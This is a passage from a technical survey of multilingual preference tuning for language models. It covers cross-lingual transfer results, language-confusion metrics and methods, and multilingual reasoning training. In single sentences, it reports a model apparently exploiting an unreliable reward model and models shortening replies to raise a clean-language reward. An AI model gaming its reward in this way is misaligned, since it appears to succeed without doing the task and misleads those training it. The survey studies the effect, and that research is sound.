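| English, 50,000 | DPO | 43.3 / 40.6 | 52.0 / 33.5 | 42.9 / 40.9 |
| English, 50,000 | RLOO | 46.4 / 38.9 | 47.5 / 38.5 | 46.3 / 39.3 |
| 5 languages, 10,000 each | DPO | 43.8 / 39.1 | 50.5 / 28.5 | 43.3 / 39.5 |
| 5 languages, 10,000 each | RLOO | 54.4 / 35.8 | 55.5 / 30.5 | 54.9 / 35.5 |
| 23 languages, about 2,200 each | DPO | 47.0 / 37.1 | 44.5 / 36.5 | – |
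| 23 languages, about 2,200 each | RLOO | 54.0 / 38.0 | 53.0 / 37.0 | – |
| 23 languages, 10,000 each | DPO | 50.2 / 39.0 | 57.5 / 31.0 | – |
| 23 languages, 10,000 each | RLOO | 53.4 / 37.0 | 53.0 / 35.0 | – |

After DPO on English alone, the model won 42.9 per cent of comparisons in the other 22 languages, lost 40.9 per cent and tied 16.2 per cent. Because of the ties, a win rate below 50 per cent does not mean that the model got worse. Wins minus losses is the better measure, and here it gives a gain of 2.0 points. That gain could be chance, because the standard error with 4,400 comparisons is about 1.4 points, and it is larger if translations of the same prompt tend to have the same outcome.

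The experiment's best-known result is that, with RLOO, the average win rate in untrained languages rose from 46.3 per cent with English data to 54.9 per cent with data in five languages. With DPO, the same change of data raised the win rate only from 42.9 to 43.3 per cent. The averages cover different sets of languages, 22 for the English data and 18 for the five-language data, but dropping four languages is unlikely to explain the whole RLOO gap.

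RLOO had a higher average win rate than DPO with every mixture. The gap was largest with five languages, at 10.6 points (54.4 against 43.8). However, when both models were trained on English alone and GPT-4 Turbo compared them directly on English prompts, the DPO model won 46.5 per cent of the time and lost 37.5 per cent.

Under the fixed budget, training on 23 languages instead of one raised DPO's overall lead (wins minus losses) from 2.7 to 9.9 points, while its lead in English fell from 18.5 to 8.0. The English figures come from 200 prompts and have standard errors of about 6 points, so part of that fall may be noise. With 10,000 pairs per language, the lead in English rose to 26.5 points. A budget that grows with the number of languages therefore seems to avoid this trade-off.

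Training with RLOO on more than five languages did not improve chat performance, but in a separate test on news summaries in 15 languages, its win rate rose from 65.1 per cent with five training languages to 70.7 per cent with 23. More data did not help further, and on the largest set the model got worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit the reward model in languages where the scores were unreliable.

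The results behind these averages also varied by language. After DPO on the largest set, the model's replies in Hindi won 57.5 per cent of comparisons and lost 32.0. In Spanish they won 39.5 and lost 50.0, despite 10,000 Spanish training pairs. After RLOO, the model's replies won more comparisons than they lost in all 23 languages. Neither method changed scores on standard tests much. On a multilingual version of MMLU, for instance, the original model scored 48.2, the DPO model 48.5 and the RLOO model 48.0.

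The DPO results are harder to interpret because, outside English, one reply in each pair was a translation, and the reward model ranked the translated reply lower 91 per cent of the time. The multilingual pairs therefore taught the model to avoid translated style, which English pairs cannot teach. Some of DPO's gain from extra languages may come from this. This explanation does not apply to RLOO, which took only the prompts from the dataset and learned from its own replies.

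### English pairs or pairs in the user's language

When Dang and colleagues trained on just one language, it was always English, so they could not test whether Turkish pairs help Turkish users more than the same number of English pairs. Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025) ran that comparison for Finnish in *Got Compute, but No Data*. They first instruction-tuned Poro 34B, a model pretrained on English, Finnish and code, in both English and Finnish. For DPO they had 7,221 English pairs and 6,037 Finnish pairs, which Poro had translated from the English set. They tested with IFEval, which uses a program to check whether replies obey instructions such as including a given keyword.

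| Training | English accuracy (%) | Finnish accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 40.0 | 34.5 |
| DPO on English pairs | 43.6 | 36.7 |
| DPO on Finnish pairs | 41.8 | 36.0 |
| DPO on both | 44.7 | 37.8 |

English pairs helped Finnish at least as much as Finnish pairs did. Errors in Poro's translations or the smaller number of Finnish pairs may explain this. The combined set did best, but it had nearly twice as much data as either half, so the result does not show that a mixture beats English alone with the same amount of data. The test had 510 prompts, so differences of about a point between the DPO versions are unreliable. DPO hardly changed how often the model replied in Finnish.

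Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison in six languages with EuroLLM-9B, training it on its own replies. Pairs in the tested language beat English pairs in four of the six, but the difference was large only in Italian, where Italian pairs raised the score by 3.6 points and English pairs lowered it by 0.7. Averaged over the other five languages, English pairs raised scores slightly more, by 0.6 points against 0.3.

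It is also hard to draw a conclusion from the Italian results. Italian was the only language in which joint training on all seven made the model worse, although the data included as many Italian prompts as before. Joint training used seven times as much data in total and did better than separate training in five of the seven languages. For a smaller 3-billion-parameter model, every result was within 0.6 points of the starting score. The language of the preference pairs seems to matter little when the model already knows a group of European languages well and the training is light.

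### Languages left out of training

Two larger studies from 2026 varied the training languages more systematically, though neither used preference pairs. Dhaliwal and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, for either school mathematics or calls to software tools, with the same examples translated into each language. They compared training on English alone with training on English plus one other language.

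In languages that neither model had trained on, the bilingual model did better in 74.38 per cent of configurations (95 per cent confidence interval 67.1 to 80.5). The median gain was a modest 3.4 points for tool calls and 1.6 for mathematics. The bilingual model also did better in 75 per cent of configurations in English and 87.5 per cent in the added language.

People often cite this kind of evidence for adding languages to any post-training stage, but it has two limits for a team planning DPO. First, the models were trained only to imitate good answers, without the rejected replies that DPO uses. Second, the bilingual sets were twice as large as the English ones. The second half repeated the same problems in translation, so the models saw no new tasks but did get more training examples. The study supports adding other languages to English data more strongly than replacing English data with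 them.

Dhaliwal and colleagues also tested whether training on a variety of other languages can replace data in the user's own language. They compared a model trained on English and the target language with models trained on four, six or nine languages that did not include the target. For Spanish and Japanese, the models trained on six or nine other languages always matched or beat the one trained on the target language. For Bengali and Swahili, even the model trained on nine other languages never beat it, and matched it in only 62.5 per cent of cases.

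In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with GRPO on puzzles whose answers a program could check. They kept the amount of training equal, at 500 steps for each run, whether the prompts were in one language or drawn evenly from 11. The table shows the average gain in percentage points on new examples of the same puzzles. Korean was not among the training languages.

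| Training prompts | French | Telugu | Swahili | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 21.8 | 18.9 | 17.3 | 23.5 |
| 11 languages | 23.2 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| The tested language only | 25.6 | 31.2 | 32.2 | – |

Training on the mixture beat training on English alone in all four languages, including the one the mixture left out. Training on English alone would lower scores by only 3.8 points in French, but by 14.9 in Swahili. The advantage of training in Swahili was smaller on puzzle types that were not in the training data, with a gain of 7.4 points compared with 5.9 from English. Much of the benefit of Swahili data was therefore better performance on particular tasks in Swahili.

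Models that had already been through post-training often got much worse at hard mathematics when they were trained further without English prompts. Averaged over the 11 single-language runs, Qwen3 4B lost 15.7 points in the language it had trained on and 20.7 in the others. Training on English mostly prevented the loss, and training on the mixture did so less reliably. Dobler and colleagues ran each setting only once. A KL penalty might have limited the damage, but they did not use one. DPO's loss includes a reference model, so the same collapse may be less likely with DPO, but gains on easy tests do not rule it out.

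### Removing pairs that pull against other languages

A mixture can also fail because its languages interfere with each other. Each training pair produces a gradient, the direction in which it would move the model's parameters. If the gradients of an English pair and a Japanese pair point in opposing directions, a step that helps one undoes some of the other's effect. *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter that removes such pairs before training.

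They applied it to a procedure that needs no outside reward model. In each of five rounds, the model writes four replies to every prompt, scores them itself, and pairs the best with the worst. It then trains on those pairs with DPO and a penalty for length. From the second round on, the filter works as follows:

1. During DPO, keep a running average of the gradients for each language, compressed to save memory.
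2. Compare each language's average with those of the other languages. If two point in opposing directions, subtract the part that conflicts.
3. Add up the corrected averages to get one shared direction.
4. In the next round, calculate the gradient of every new pair, and keep the half in each language that is closest to the shared direction.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with an average gradient of (2, 0) for English and (−1, 2) for Japanese. The gradients have opposite signs for the first parameter. Subtracting the part of each gradient that conflicts with the other changes English to (1.6, 0.8) and Japanese to (0, 2), which sum to (1.6, 2.8). A new pair with gradient (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with this sum, so it would probably be kept. A pair with gradient (−2, 1) has a similarity of −0.06 and would probably be dropped.

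Li and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 prompts. They compared one multilingual model, which received 100 prompts in each of ten languages, with ten models that each received all 1,000 in one language. The table shows average win rates against the starting model, judged by GPT-4o, in the best of the five rounds.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B (%) | Gemma 2 2B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One language per model | 66.1 | 49.1 |
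| Ten languages, all pairs | 66.5 | 59.5 |
| Ten languages, random half | 66.3 | 58.0 |
| Ten languages, half with the widest score gaps | 70.6 | 67.7 |
| Ten languages, half chosen by gradient | 72.6 | 68.6 |

Even without a filter, one multilingual Llama model did as well on average as ten specialised ones, and the smaller Gemma model did much better. Win rates still fell in some languages. Llama's win rate in Arabic was 71.3 per cent with Arabic prompts alone and 64.0 with the mixture, and the gradient filter raised it only to 64.9. In Chinese, the filter more than made up for a similar drop. These drops may be due entirely to having fewer prompts rather than to interference, because the mixture had only a tenth as many in each language.

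Li and colleagues take the filter's success as evidence that languages interfere, but the fourth row of the table weakens this argument. Keeping the pairs with the widest gap between the model's own scores produced about two thirds of Llama's gain, although this method does not take conflict between languages into account. The gradient filter may work partly because it too removes badly labelled pairs. Running it on a single language would help test this, since any gain could not come from reducing conflict between languages. A team could try the score-gap filter first, because it needs less compute than calculating a gradient for every candidate pair.

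Both filters also helped in languages left out of training. In Hindi, for example, Llama's final win rate was 65.0 per cent without a filter, 71.0 with the score-gap filter and 73.8 with the gradient filter.

### Ranking English and target-language replies together

Another approach is to use English pairs to steer training in a weaker language. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, call their version Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO). For a Swahili prompt, it ranks four replies in this order:

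1. the good reply in Swahili
2. the good reply in English
3. the poor reply in Swahili
4. the poor reply in English

The model learns from all six comparisons between these replies. With s for a reply's implicit reward, the ranking loss is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{above}\ j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$$

Each term is the ordinary DPO loss for two replies, multiplied by a weight Δ that grows with the gap between the two replies' values. Lee and colleagues chose values of 9, 7, 5 and 4 for the four replies so that quality would count for more than language. The good and poor Swahili replies are 4 apart, compared with 2 for the two good replies. The full loss also includes a likelihood term for the good Swahili reply.

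However, the weight also depends on how close two replies are in the model's current ranking. Once the model ranks the replies correctly, CRPO's formula gives a weight of about 0.74 to the contrast between the two good replies and 0.52 to the contrast between good and poor Swahili. CRPO therefore still puts considerable pressure on the model to reply in Swahili.

Lee and colleagues translated 3,000 English preference pairs into each of five languages and trained a separate model on each language paired with English. The baseline was DPO with a likelihood term, trained on the same pairs in both languages. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against a model with instruction tuning alone.

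| Model | Method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | DPO | 57.8 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | CRPO | 64.2 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 60.2 | 59.2 | 65.0 | 46.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | CRPO | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 55.7 | 56.0 | 51.5 | 28.0 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | CRPO | 62.8 | 66.8 | 62.9 | 50.8 | 48.7 |

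All three models performed worse in Swahili and Bengali after DPO than after instruction tuning alone, even though the training data included both languages. CRPO beat DPO everywhere, but it brought Swahili and Bengali clearly above 50 per cent only with Llama-3-8B. Lee and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to unstable training in languages in which the model has little proficiency.

Some of CRPO's advantage in Swahili probably comes from the language of the replies, since the judge marked down replies in the wrong language. A variant that ranked even the poor Swahili reply above the good English one did better still in Swahili with Llama-3-8B, at 67.4 per cent. It did worse in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean.

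The CRPO model's English replies also beat those of the instruction-tuned model in all 15 combinations of model and target language. They had a higher win rate than the DPO model's in 12 of the 15. The exceptions were Llama-3-8B trained with Chinese, and Mistral-7B trained with Chinese or Korean. With Mistral and Chinese the difference was large, at 50.6 per cent for CRPO against 61.3 for DPO. A team that uses CRPO should therefore test English as well. It should also expect training to need more compute, because each step processes four replies instead of two.

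### What speaks for each choice

Pretraining coverage probably matters most. If the model already handles its users' languages well after pretraining, as Poro did with Finnish, English-only DPO is a reasonable start, especially when the only alternative is poor machine translation. The resulting model still needs testing in each language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) trained models on decision tasks rather than preferences, and found that training on English-only retrieval data cut Tamil retrieval accuracy from 93.7 to 67.0 per cent, while English accuracy stayed within 3 points of its earlier score.

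Training on a handful of varied languages makes more sense when the team serves many languages but has good data in only some of them. The case is strongest for online training with a reward model that works across languages, where five languages did much better than English alone in the 23-language experiment. With offline DPO, five languages barely beat English in the languages left out of training. In either case, English should stay in the mixture, because results on hard mathematics got worse without it.

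Training on every served language helps most with those the model handles badly, provided it can write them at all. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* replaced part of an English training set with data in another language. Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay, where the models were already close to their English level, gained at most 2.3 points. Under a fixed budget, an equal split therefore wastes data on languages that would have improved anyway, and a team should give more to the weak ones. For a language the model can barely write, such as Swahili for Mistral-7B, ordinary DPO pairs may do harm. Continued pretraining or instruction data should come first, and CRPO is worth trying afterwards.

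Model size is a less useful guide to how many languages to train on. Dhaliwal and colleagues found that too many languages clearly hurt only their 0.6-billion-parameter model, and only on tool calls, where results declined after four or five languages. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gained more from training on ten languages together than the 8-billion-parameter Llama did. Small models therefore do not necessarily need fewer languages, but none of these studies trained a model that small on 23. The Finnish experiment trained a much larger model, with 34 billion parameters, on only two languages.

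Data quality can outweigh all of these considerations. Two thousand Swahili pairs with unreliable labels may be less useful than the English pairs they replace. Few of these experiments compared languages under DPO with the total number of pairs held constant, so a team has good reason to run its own pilot. The pilot would compare training on English alone with training on the planned mixture, using the same number of pairs for each and reporting results separately for every language the team serves.

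## Keeping replies in the user's language

A model has to reply in the user's language, whichever languages a team trains it on. It can answer a Swahili question correctly but in English. Ordinary preference pairs do little to prevent this. Pairs that reject a reply for being in the wrong language can help, but training on them may also lower accuracy.

### Pass rates for lines and words

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, built the Language Confusion Benchmark to measure how often models reply in a language the user did not ask for. Sometimes the whole reply is in the wrong language, as when Llama 3 70B replied in English to a Japanese request for an article about rowing. In line-level confusion, part of the reply is in another language. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, began an answer in Chinese about the uses of oil and finished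 it in German. In word-level confusion, a word from another language appears in a line that is otherwise in the right one, as when Command R put the English word *would* in the middle of a Korean sentence.

The benchmark has about 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. In the monolingual part, the user writes in one language and expects a reply in it. In the cross-lingual part, an English prompt asks for a reply in another language. A program identifies the language of each line longer than four words and then looks for stray words. This gives two pass rates:

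$$\text{line-level pass rate}=\frac{\text{replies with no wrong line}}{\text{all replies}}$$

$$\text{word-level pass rate}=\frac{\text{replies with no wrong line and no stray word}}{\text{replies with no wrong line}}$$

Suppose a model writes 100 replies to Korean prompts. Twenty contain a line of English, and 4 of the other 80 contain a stray English word. The line-level pass rate is 80 per cent, and the word-level pass rate, which covers only the 80 replies that passed at line level, is 95 per cent. The word-level rate means little without the line-level rate, because a model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English still gets a word-level pass rate of 100 per cent if its one Arabic reply has no stray English words.

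The word test also misses English words in languages with a Latin script, because there it checks only for characters from other scripts. It checks for English dictionary words only in languages with a non-Latin script. It would catch a Chinese character in a Spanish word, but it would miss "minerals" in the Swahili sentence *Kwa sababu mito hubeba minerals hadi baharini* ("Because rivers carry minerals to the sea"). The benchmark also does not include Swahili.

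Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, checked for Latin letters in translations into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, using only sentences whose human translation has none. They did not use the benchmark because some of its prompts call for mixed language and its detector makes mistakes. Latin letters appeared in 0.67 per cent of GPT-5-Chat's translations and 5.07 per cent of Qwen3-235B-Instruct's.

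### Stray words after preference tuning

Marchisio and colleagues also followed one model through training, giving the base version of Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere, either English-only or multilingual tuning. The multilingual tuning used instruction data that was 90 per cent English and preference data that was 50 per cent English. The table shows pass rates in per cent.

| Training | Monolingual, lines | Monolingual, words | Cross-lingual, lines | Cross-lingual, words |
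|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instruction tuning | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 | 91.7 |
| English instruction and preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 | 90.0 |
| Multilingual instruction and preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 | 86.9 |

Preference tuning lowered the word-level pass rate in all four comparisons, by 2.1 to 5.3 points. Repeated tests of the finished Command R varied by up to 1.5 points, so the smallest drop is the least certain. But when the prompt named a reply language, preference tuning raised the line-level pass rate by 7.4 points with English data and 11.2 with multilingual data, probably because the model had become better at following instructions. On monolingual prompts, preference tuning on English data also lowered the line-level pass rate, especially in Hindi, where it fell from 59.6 to 46.0.

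Marchisio and colleagues suggest that likelihood displacement may cause the stray words. If preference tuning lowers the probability of tokens that appear often in training, such as common English words, then rarer tokens become relatively more likely, including some in the wrong language. They present this as a hypothesis and did not measure the probabilities. The hypothesis also does not fit the results neatly, because the stray words the detector counts in these languages are English.

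More recent models show a similar pattern. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, found that words and characters from unrelated languages, such as Russian in a Korean reply, were more common in models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning than in base models. However, these models have been through several training stages, so the preference stage may not be the cause.

### Why ordinary pairs do not teach the reply language

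The text of a reply determines its language, so the probability of the reply can be split into two factors:

$$\pi(y|x)=\pi(\ell|x)\;\pi(y|\ell,x)$$

Here π(ℓ|x) is the probability that the model replies to prompt x in language ℓ, and π(y|ℓ,x) is the probability of reply y given that the model replies in that language. If both replies in a preference pair are in Swahili, π(ℓ|x) is the same for both and cancels in the DPO loss, so the model's chance of answering in Swahili could fall from 90 to 30 per cent without changing the loss.

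If the chosen reply is in Swahili and the rejected one is in English, the language factors no longer cancel. Suppose the chance of a Swahili reply falls from 90 to 30 per cent, the chance of an English one rises from 10 to 70 per cent, and nothing else changes. With β at 0.1, the loss on this pair rises from 0.693 to 0.857, so training pushes the model back towards Swahili.

Ordinary pairs can still change the reply language as a side effect, though they hardly did so in the Finnish experiment with Poro 34B.

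### Rejecting replies in the wrong language

In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) built about 10,000 preference pairs from Korean prompts. In each pair, the chosen reply was in Korean and the rejected reply was its English counterpart. They trained two small models with ORPO, which adds a preference term to the instruction-tuning loss, and compared ORPO with DPO and with instruction tuning on the Korean replies alone.

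The models were tested at several sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model pick less likely tokens more often, which gives more varied text. For OLMo 2 7B, the table shows the percentage of replies in which more than 90% of the sentences were almost entirely Korean.

| Temperature | Before training | Instruction tuning | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 92.7 | 99.7 |
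| 1.0 | 46.0 | 99.8 | 89.4 | 99.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 96.8 | 52.1 | 96.8 |

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning without any rejected replies did just as well as training that penalised unwanted languages. They conclude that the penalty works, but most of the benefit seems to come from imitating good Korean. ORPO created the largest gap in probability between Korean and mixed-language replies, but this made no visible difference to the text the models wrote.

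The form of the pairs may explain why DPO did worse. The rejected replies were in English from the first word, so DPO mostly trained the model to make English less likely after other English. This gave it little training in avoiding an English word halfway through a Korean sentence. Instruction tuning raises the probability of the right Korean token at every position, which lowers the probability of all other tokens there. This explanation is an inference, and the DPO runs also used a different optimiser and batch size.

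Training with ORPO or similar methods may reduce accuracy. ORPO did not significantly reduce it on a Korean question-answering test, but when Zhang, Huang and colleagues tried a similar method on multilingual data, accuracy on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, fell from 61.4 to 57.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 46.1 to 43.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

Pairs that only ever reject English carry another risk, which is that the model may start answering English prompts in Korean. Cross-Lingual Optimization (CLO), from Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models*, uses pairs in both directions. With Swahili as the target language, they are:

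| Prompt | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Swahili | English |
| English | English | Swahili |

A model cannot do well on both pairs by always favouring Swahili. Before training, the two DPO losses add up to 1.386. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probability of the Swahili reply rises by 5 relative to the English one, whatever the prompt. The loss on the first pair falls to 0.474, but the loss on the second rises to 0.974, which brings the total up to 1.448. If the reply in the prompt's language gains the same margin instead, the total falls to 0.948. CLO combines these losses with an instruction-tuning loss on the Swahili reply.

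The CLO experiments used 6,400 English examples, machine-translated into each of six languages, to train five base models for each language. GPT-4o compared the trained models' replies with those of models that had only been instruction-tuned on the same data, with instructions to account for replies in the wrong language. For Llama-3-8B in Swahili, CLO had a win rate of 83.0 per cent, compared with 65.4 for instruction tuning followed by ordinary DPO on the same cross-lingual pairs. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 51.3 and 35.4. CLO also won more than half of the target-language comparisons for every other model and language.

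These win rates reflect both the language of a reply and its quality, and Lee and colleagues did not report pass rates. When they told both models in the prompt to answer in the user's language, the Swahili win rate for Llama-3-8B fell from 83.0 to 70.8 per cent, so reply language probably accounts for some but not all of CLO's advantage. On a translated version of MMLU that also accepted answers in English, CLO scored 33.4 per cent in Swahili and instruction tuning 27.6, although guessing would give about 25.

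CLO trains only the model's attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, because earlier research linked these layers to language ability. This worked in Chinese and Korean, but in Swahili the resulting Llama 2 model won only 29.7 per cent of comparisons with a version that had all its parameters trained. Training all the parameters is probably the better choice for a low-resource language.

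### Correcting one token at a time

DPO treats a reply as a unit. If the rejected reply is 200 tokens of Korean with one Ukrainian word in it, DPO lowers the probability of the whole reply, including the 199 tokens that were fine.

Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, train only at the point where the language goes wrong. Their method, Token-Level Policy Optimization, works as follows:

1. The model writes a reply, and a program finds the first token in the wrong language. Replies without such a token are not used.
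2. The program lists the 16 tokens that the model considered most likely at that position.
3. The model continues from each candidate for three more tokens, which shows whether the candidate leads to a word in the wrong language.
4. Training raises the probability of the good candidates and lowers that of the bad ones, with limits on how far the model can move.

Suppose the only candidates are a Ukrainian token with a probability of 0.5 and two Korean tokens with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. TLPO gives them training weights of −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. The more likely Korean token gets the larger weight, which helps to preserve the model's existing preference between the two.

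Choo and colleagues tested the method on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. For DPO and ORPO, they sampled 16 replies to each prompt and paired a clean one with a confused one. For instruction tuning, they used answers from an existing dataset. They also tried GRPO with a reward for clean replies, but three of the four models then gave shorter replies, presumably because short replies are less likely to be confused.

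The experiment was run under two rules, one that ignored English and one that counted any English as confusion. In the table, the pass rate is the percentage of replies with no words in a wrong language, and accuracy is the average over ten tests.

| Training | Pass rate, English ignored | Accuracy | Pass rate, English counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.68 | 58.35 | 63.27 | 58.24 |
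| Instruction tuning | 99.14 | 50.71 | 47.20 | 50.71 |
| DPO | 98.31 | 55.94 | 72.73 | 54.60 |
| ORPO | 97.27 | 55.12 | 69.75 | 54.61 |
| TLPO | 99.19 | 58.08 | 77.59 | 56.17 |

TLPO had the best pass rate and the smallest loss of accuracy under both rules. Its accuracy barely fell when English was ignored. When English counted as confusion, its accuracy fell by about 2 points and more than a fifth of its replies still failed.

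Instruction tuning has identical accuracy under both rules on every test, so the same set of models was probably scored in two ways. If so, suppressing English did not cause the drop from 58.24 to 50.71. The drop more likely comes from imitating the dataset's answers, whereas the other three methods learned from the model's own replies. The low pass rate of 47.20 may mean that the dataset's answers contained English terms.

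### Why suppressing English can cost accuracy

The strict rule, which suppresses English, lowered accuracy by 1.9 points for TLPO, 1.3 for DPO and 0.5 for ORPO, compared with the other version of each method. Choo and colleagues think the strict rule distorts what the models know, because English is their main language for knowledge and reasoning.

This could happen because Korean text about computing or medicine often contains English abbreviations and technical terms. A model that has mostly seen a term in English may choose a worse word if it has to avoid the English one. The tests also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, so the strict rule could affect the language of their reasoning too.

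The damage also extended to English tasks, where English is the right language. With TLPO, accuracy on an English instruction-following test was 69.22 when training ignored English and 65.76 when it did not. One reason may be that the effect of training spreads beyond the tokens it targets. In a separate analysis, making three wrong-language tokens less likely also made other tokens less likely, though they were not among the candidates. This spread is useful for keeping Ukrainian out of Korean replies, but harmful if it makes English less likely where the user wants it.

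For most uses, a team should therefore allow ordinary English terms. The team then needs a separate line-level test, because a rule that ignores English will also pass a reply written wholly in English to a Korean prompt. TLPO's detector also identifies languages by script, so it cannot tell English words from Swahili ones. For Swahili, a team would have to replace it with a reliable way of finding English words.

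Another option is to leave the model unchanged and filter its output. Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained a small network that blocks tokens in an unsuitable script as the model writes. For Qwen3-8B, it cut the share of translations with stray Latin letters from 12.1 to 2.0 per cent and left accuracy on INCLUDE about the same. But in translations where Latin letters were acceptable, it also cut the share containing them from 46.3 to 25.9 per cent, below the 38.4 per cent in human translations. Because the filter works by script, it cannot separate English from Swahili either.

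### A check before and after training

A team can measure these effects by running the same prompts through the model before and after preference optimisation. It should report line-level and word-level pass rates separately for each language, prompt type and temperature.

Raising the temperature adds stray words in the wrong language more than it adds whole lines. When Marchisio and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, Command R's word-level pass rate on monolingual prompts fell from 97.2 to 86.5 per cent, while its line-level pass rate fell only from 98.8 to 96.8 per cent. The check should include the temperature that users will get and a higher one, since a problem may not appear at low temperatures. Models can still switch language at a temperature of 0, where they always pick the most likely token. Zhang, Huang and colleagues examined the points where Qwen3-8B could switch language and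 found that the wrong-language token was the most likely one 57 per cent of the time.

Prompts should also vary in difficulty. In the cross-lingual part of the benchmark, Command R's line-level pass rate was 89.7 per cent on prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, but 39.0 per cent on complex prompts written for the test.

The check should also include requests that mix languages. In 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English, Oh and colleagues found that users named the reply language only about 13 per cent of the time. People can usually infer it from the task. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article probably wants it in Korean, but if they ask for corrections to an English letter, they want the letter in English. On requests like these, five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose the expected language only 58 to 68 per cent of the time. They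 almost always chose correctly when the prompt named the language.

A set of prompts for Swahili could include the following:

| Request | Expected reply |
|---|---|
| *Kwa nini maji ya bahari yana chumvi?* ("Why is sea water salty?") | Swahili |
| The same question in English, with "Reply in Swahili" | Swahili |
| A Swahili request to summarise an English article | Swahili |
| A Swahili request to correct an English letter | The letter in English; comments may be in Swahili |
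| A Swahili request for a Python program | Code, with the explanation in Swahili |
| An English question containing a few Swahili words | English |

Training against English replies could worsen the case in the last row. Even without such training, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 8.8 per cent of the time when an English question contained some Chinese phrases. Oh and colleagues found that DPO on about 1,000 examples with mixed-language prompts substantially reduced such errors, so a team that finds this problem can add similar pairs.

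For prompts that call for two languages, the program should check only the part of the reply whose language is fixed, such as the corrected letter. A Swahili speaker should also read a sample of passing and failing replies, because automatic tests can miss English words in Swahili text and wrongly flag names or loanwords. The team should record reply lengths too, since a model can raise its pass rate just by writing less. With 100 prompts in a group and a pass rate near 95 per cent, the standard error is about 2 points, so detecting a small change takes several hundred prompts per group.

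## Training models to reason in other languages

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. The working may be in English even when the answer is in the user's language, and a user who reads only Swahili cannot check it. Training a model to reason in Swahili avoids this but may leave it able to solve fewer problems. Researchers have tried such training with both DPO and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the two sets of experiments support different conclusions.

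### Ranking solutions by agreement with English

An early DPO method came from She, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *MAPO*. They assumed that a model reasons best in English and trained it to reason the same way in other languages. They began with models that instruction tuning had already taught to solve school mathematics problems in ten languages. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem in, for example, Swahili, and one in English.
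2. A separate translation model reads each Swahili solution and calculates how probable the English solution is as its translation.
3. In each pair of Swahili solutions, the one with the higher score is the chosen reply.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the improved model writes new solutions for the next round.

An invented example is the problem *Juma ananunua masanduku 3 yenye mayai 12 kila moja. Ana mayai mangapi?* ("Juma buys 3 boxes with 12 eggs each. How many eggs does he have?"). The English solution multiplies 3 by 12 and gets 36. One Swahili solution does the same, and another adds the numbers and gets 15. The translation model might assign the English solution a log-probability of −20 given the first Swahili solution and −45 given the second, so the first becomes the chosen reply. The method needs no answer key, but it can carry mistakes from English into Swahili. If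 the English solution had added the numbers, the wrong Swahili solution would have been chosen.

The table shows average accuracy over ten languages after three rounds of DPO. MGSM resembles the models' instruction-tuning data, while MSVAMP contains school problems from a different source. The fourth column is for models that had further instruction tuning on their own correct solutions.

| Model | Test | Before (%) | Further instruction tuning (%) | MAPO with DPO (%) |
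|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathOctopus 7B | MSVAMP | 41.2 | 48.7 | 57.4 |
| MathOctopus 7B | MGSM | 39.5 | 34.4 | 41.6 |
| MetaMathOctopus 7B | MSVAMP | 53.0 | 56.7 | 64.7 |
| MetaMathOctopus 7B | MGSM | 45.5 | 41.6 | 51.6 |
| MistralMathOctopus 7B | MSVAMP | 59.0 | 66.0 | 74.6 |
| MistralMathOctopus 7B | MGSM | 58.0 | 55.4 | 67.3 |

DPO improved both scores for all three models, while further instruction tuning lowered every MGSM score. The extra rounds do not explain DPO's advantage on MSVAMP, because MathOctopus had already reached 54.9 after the first round. Scores also rose in languages where the models were weak. MathOctopus's Swahili score on MSVAMP rose from 39.4 to 56.0, but its English score on MGSM fell from 52.0 to 45.6.

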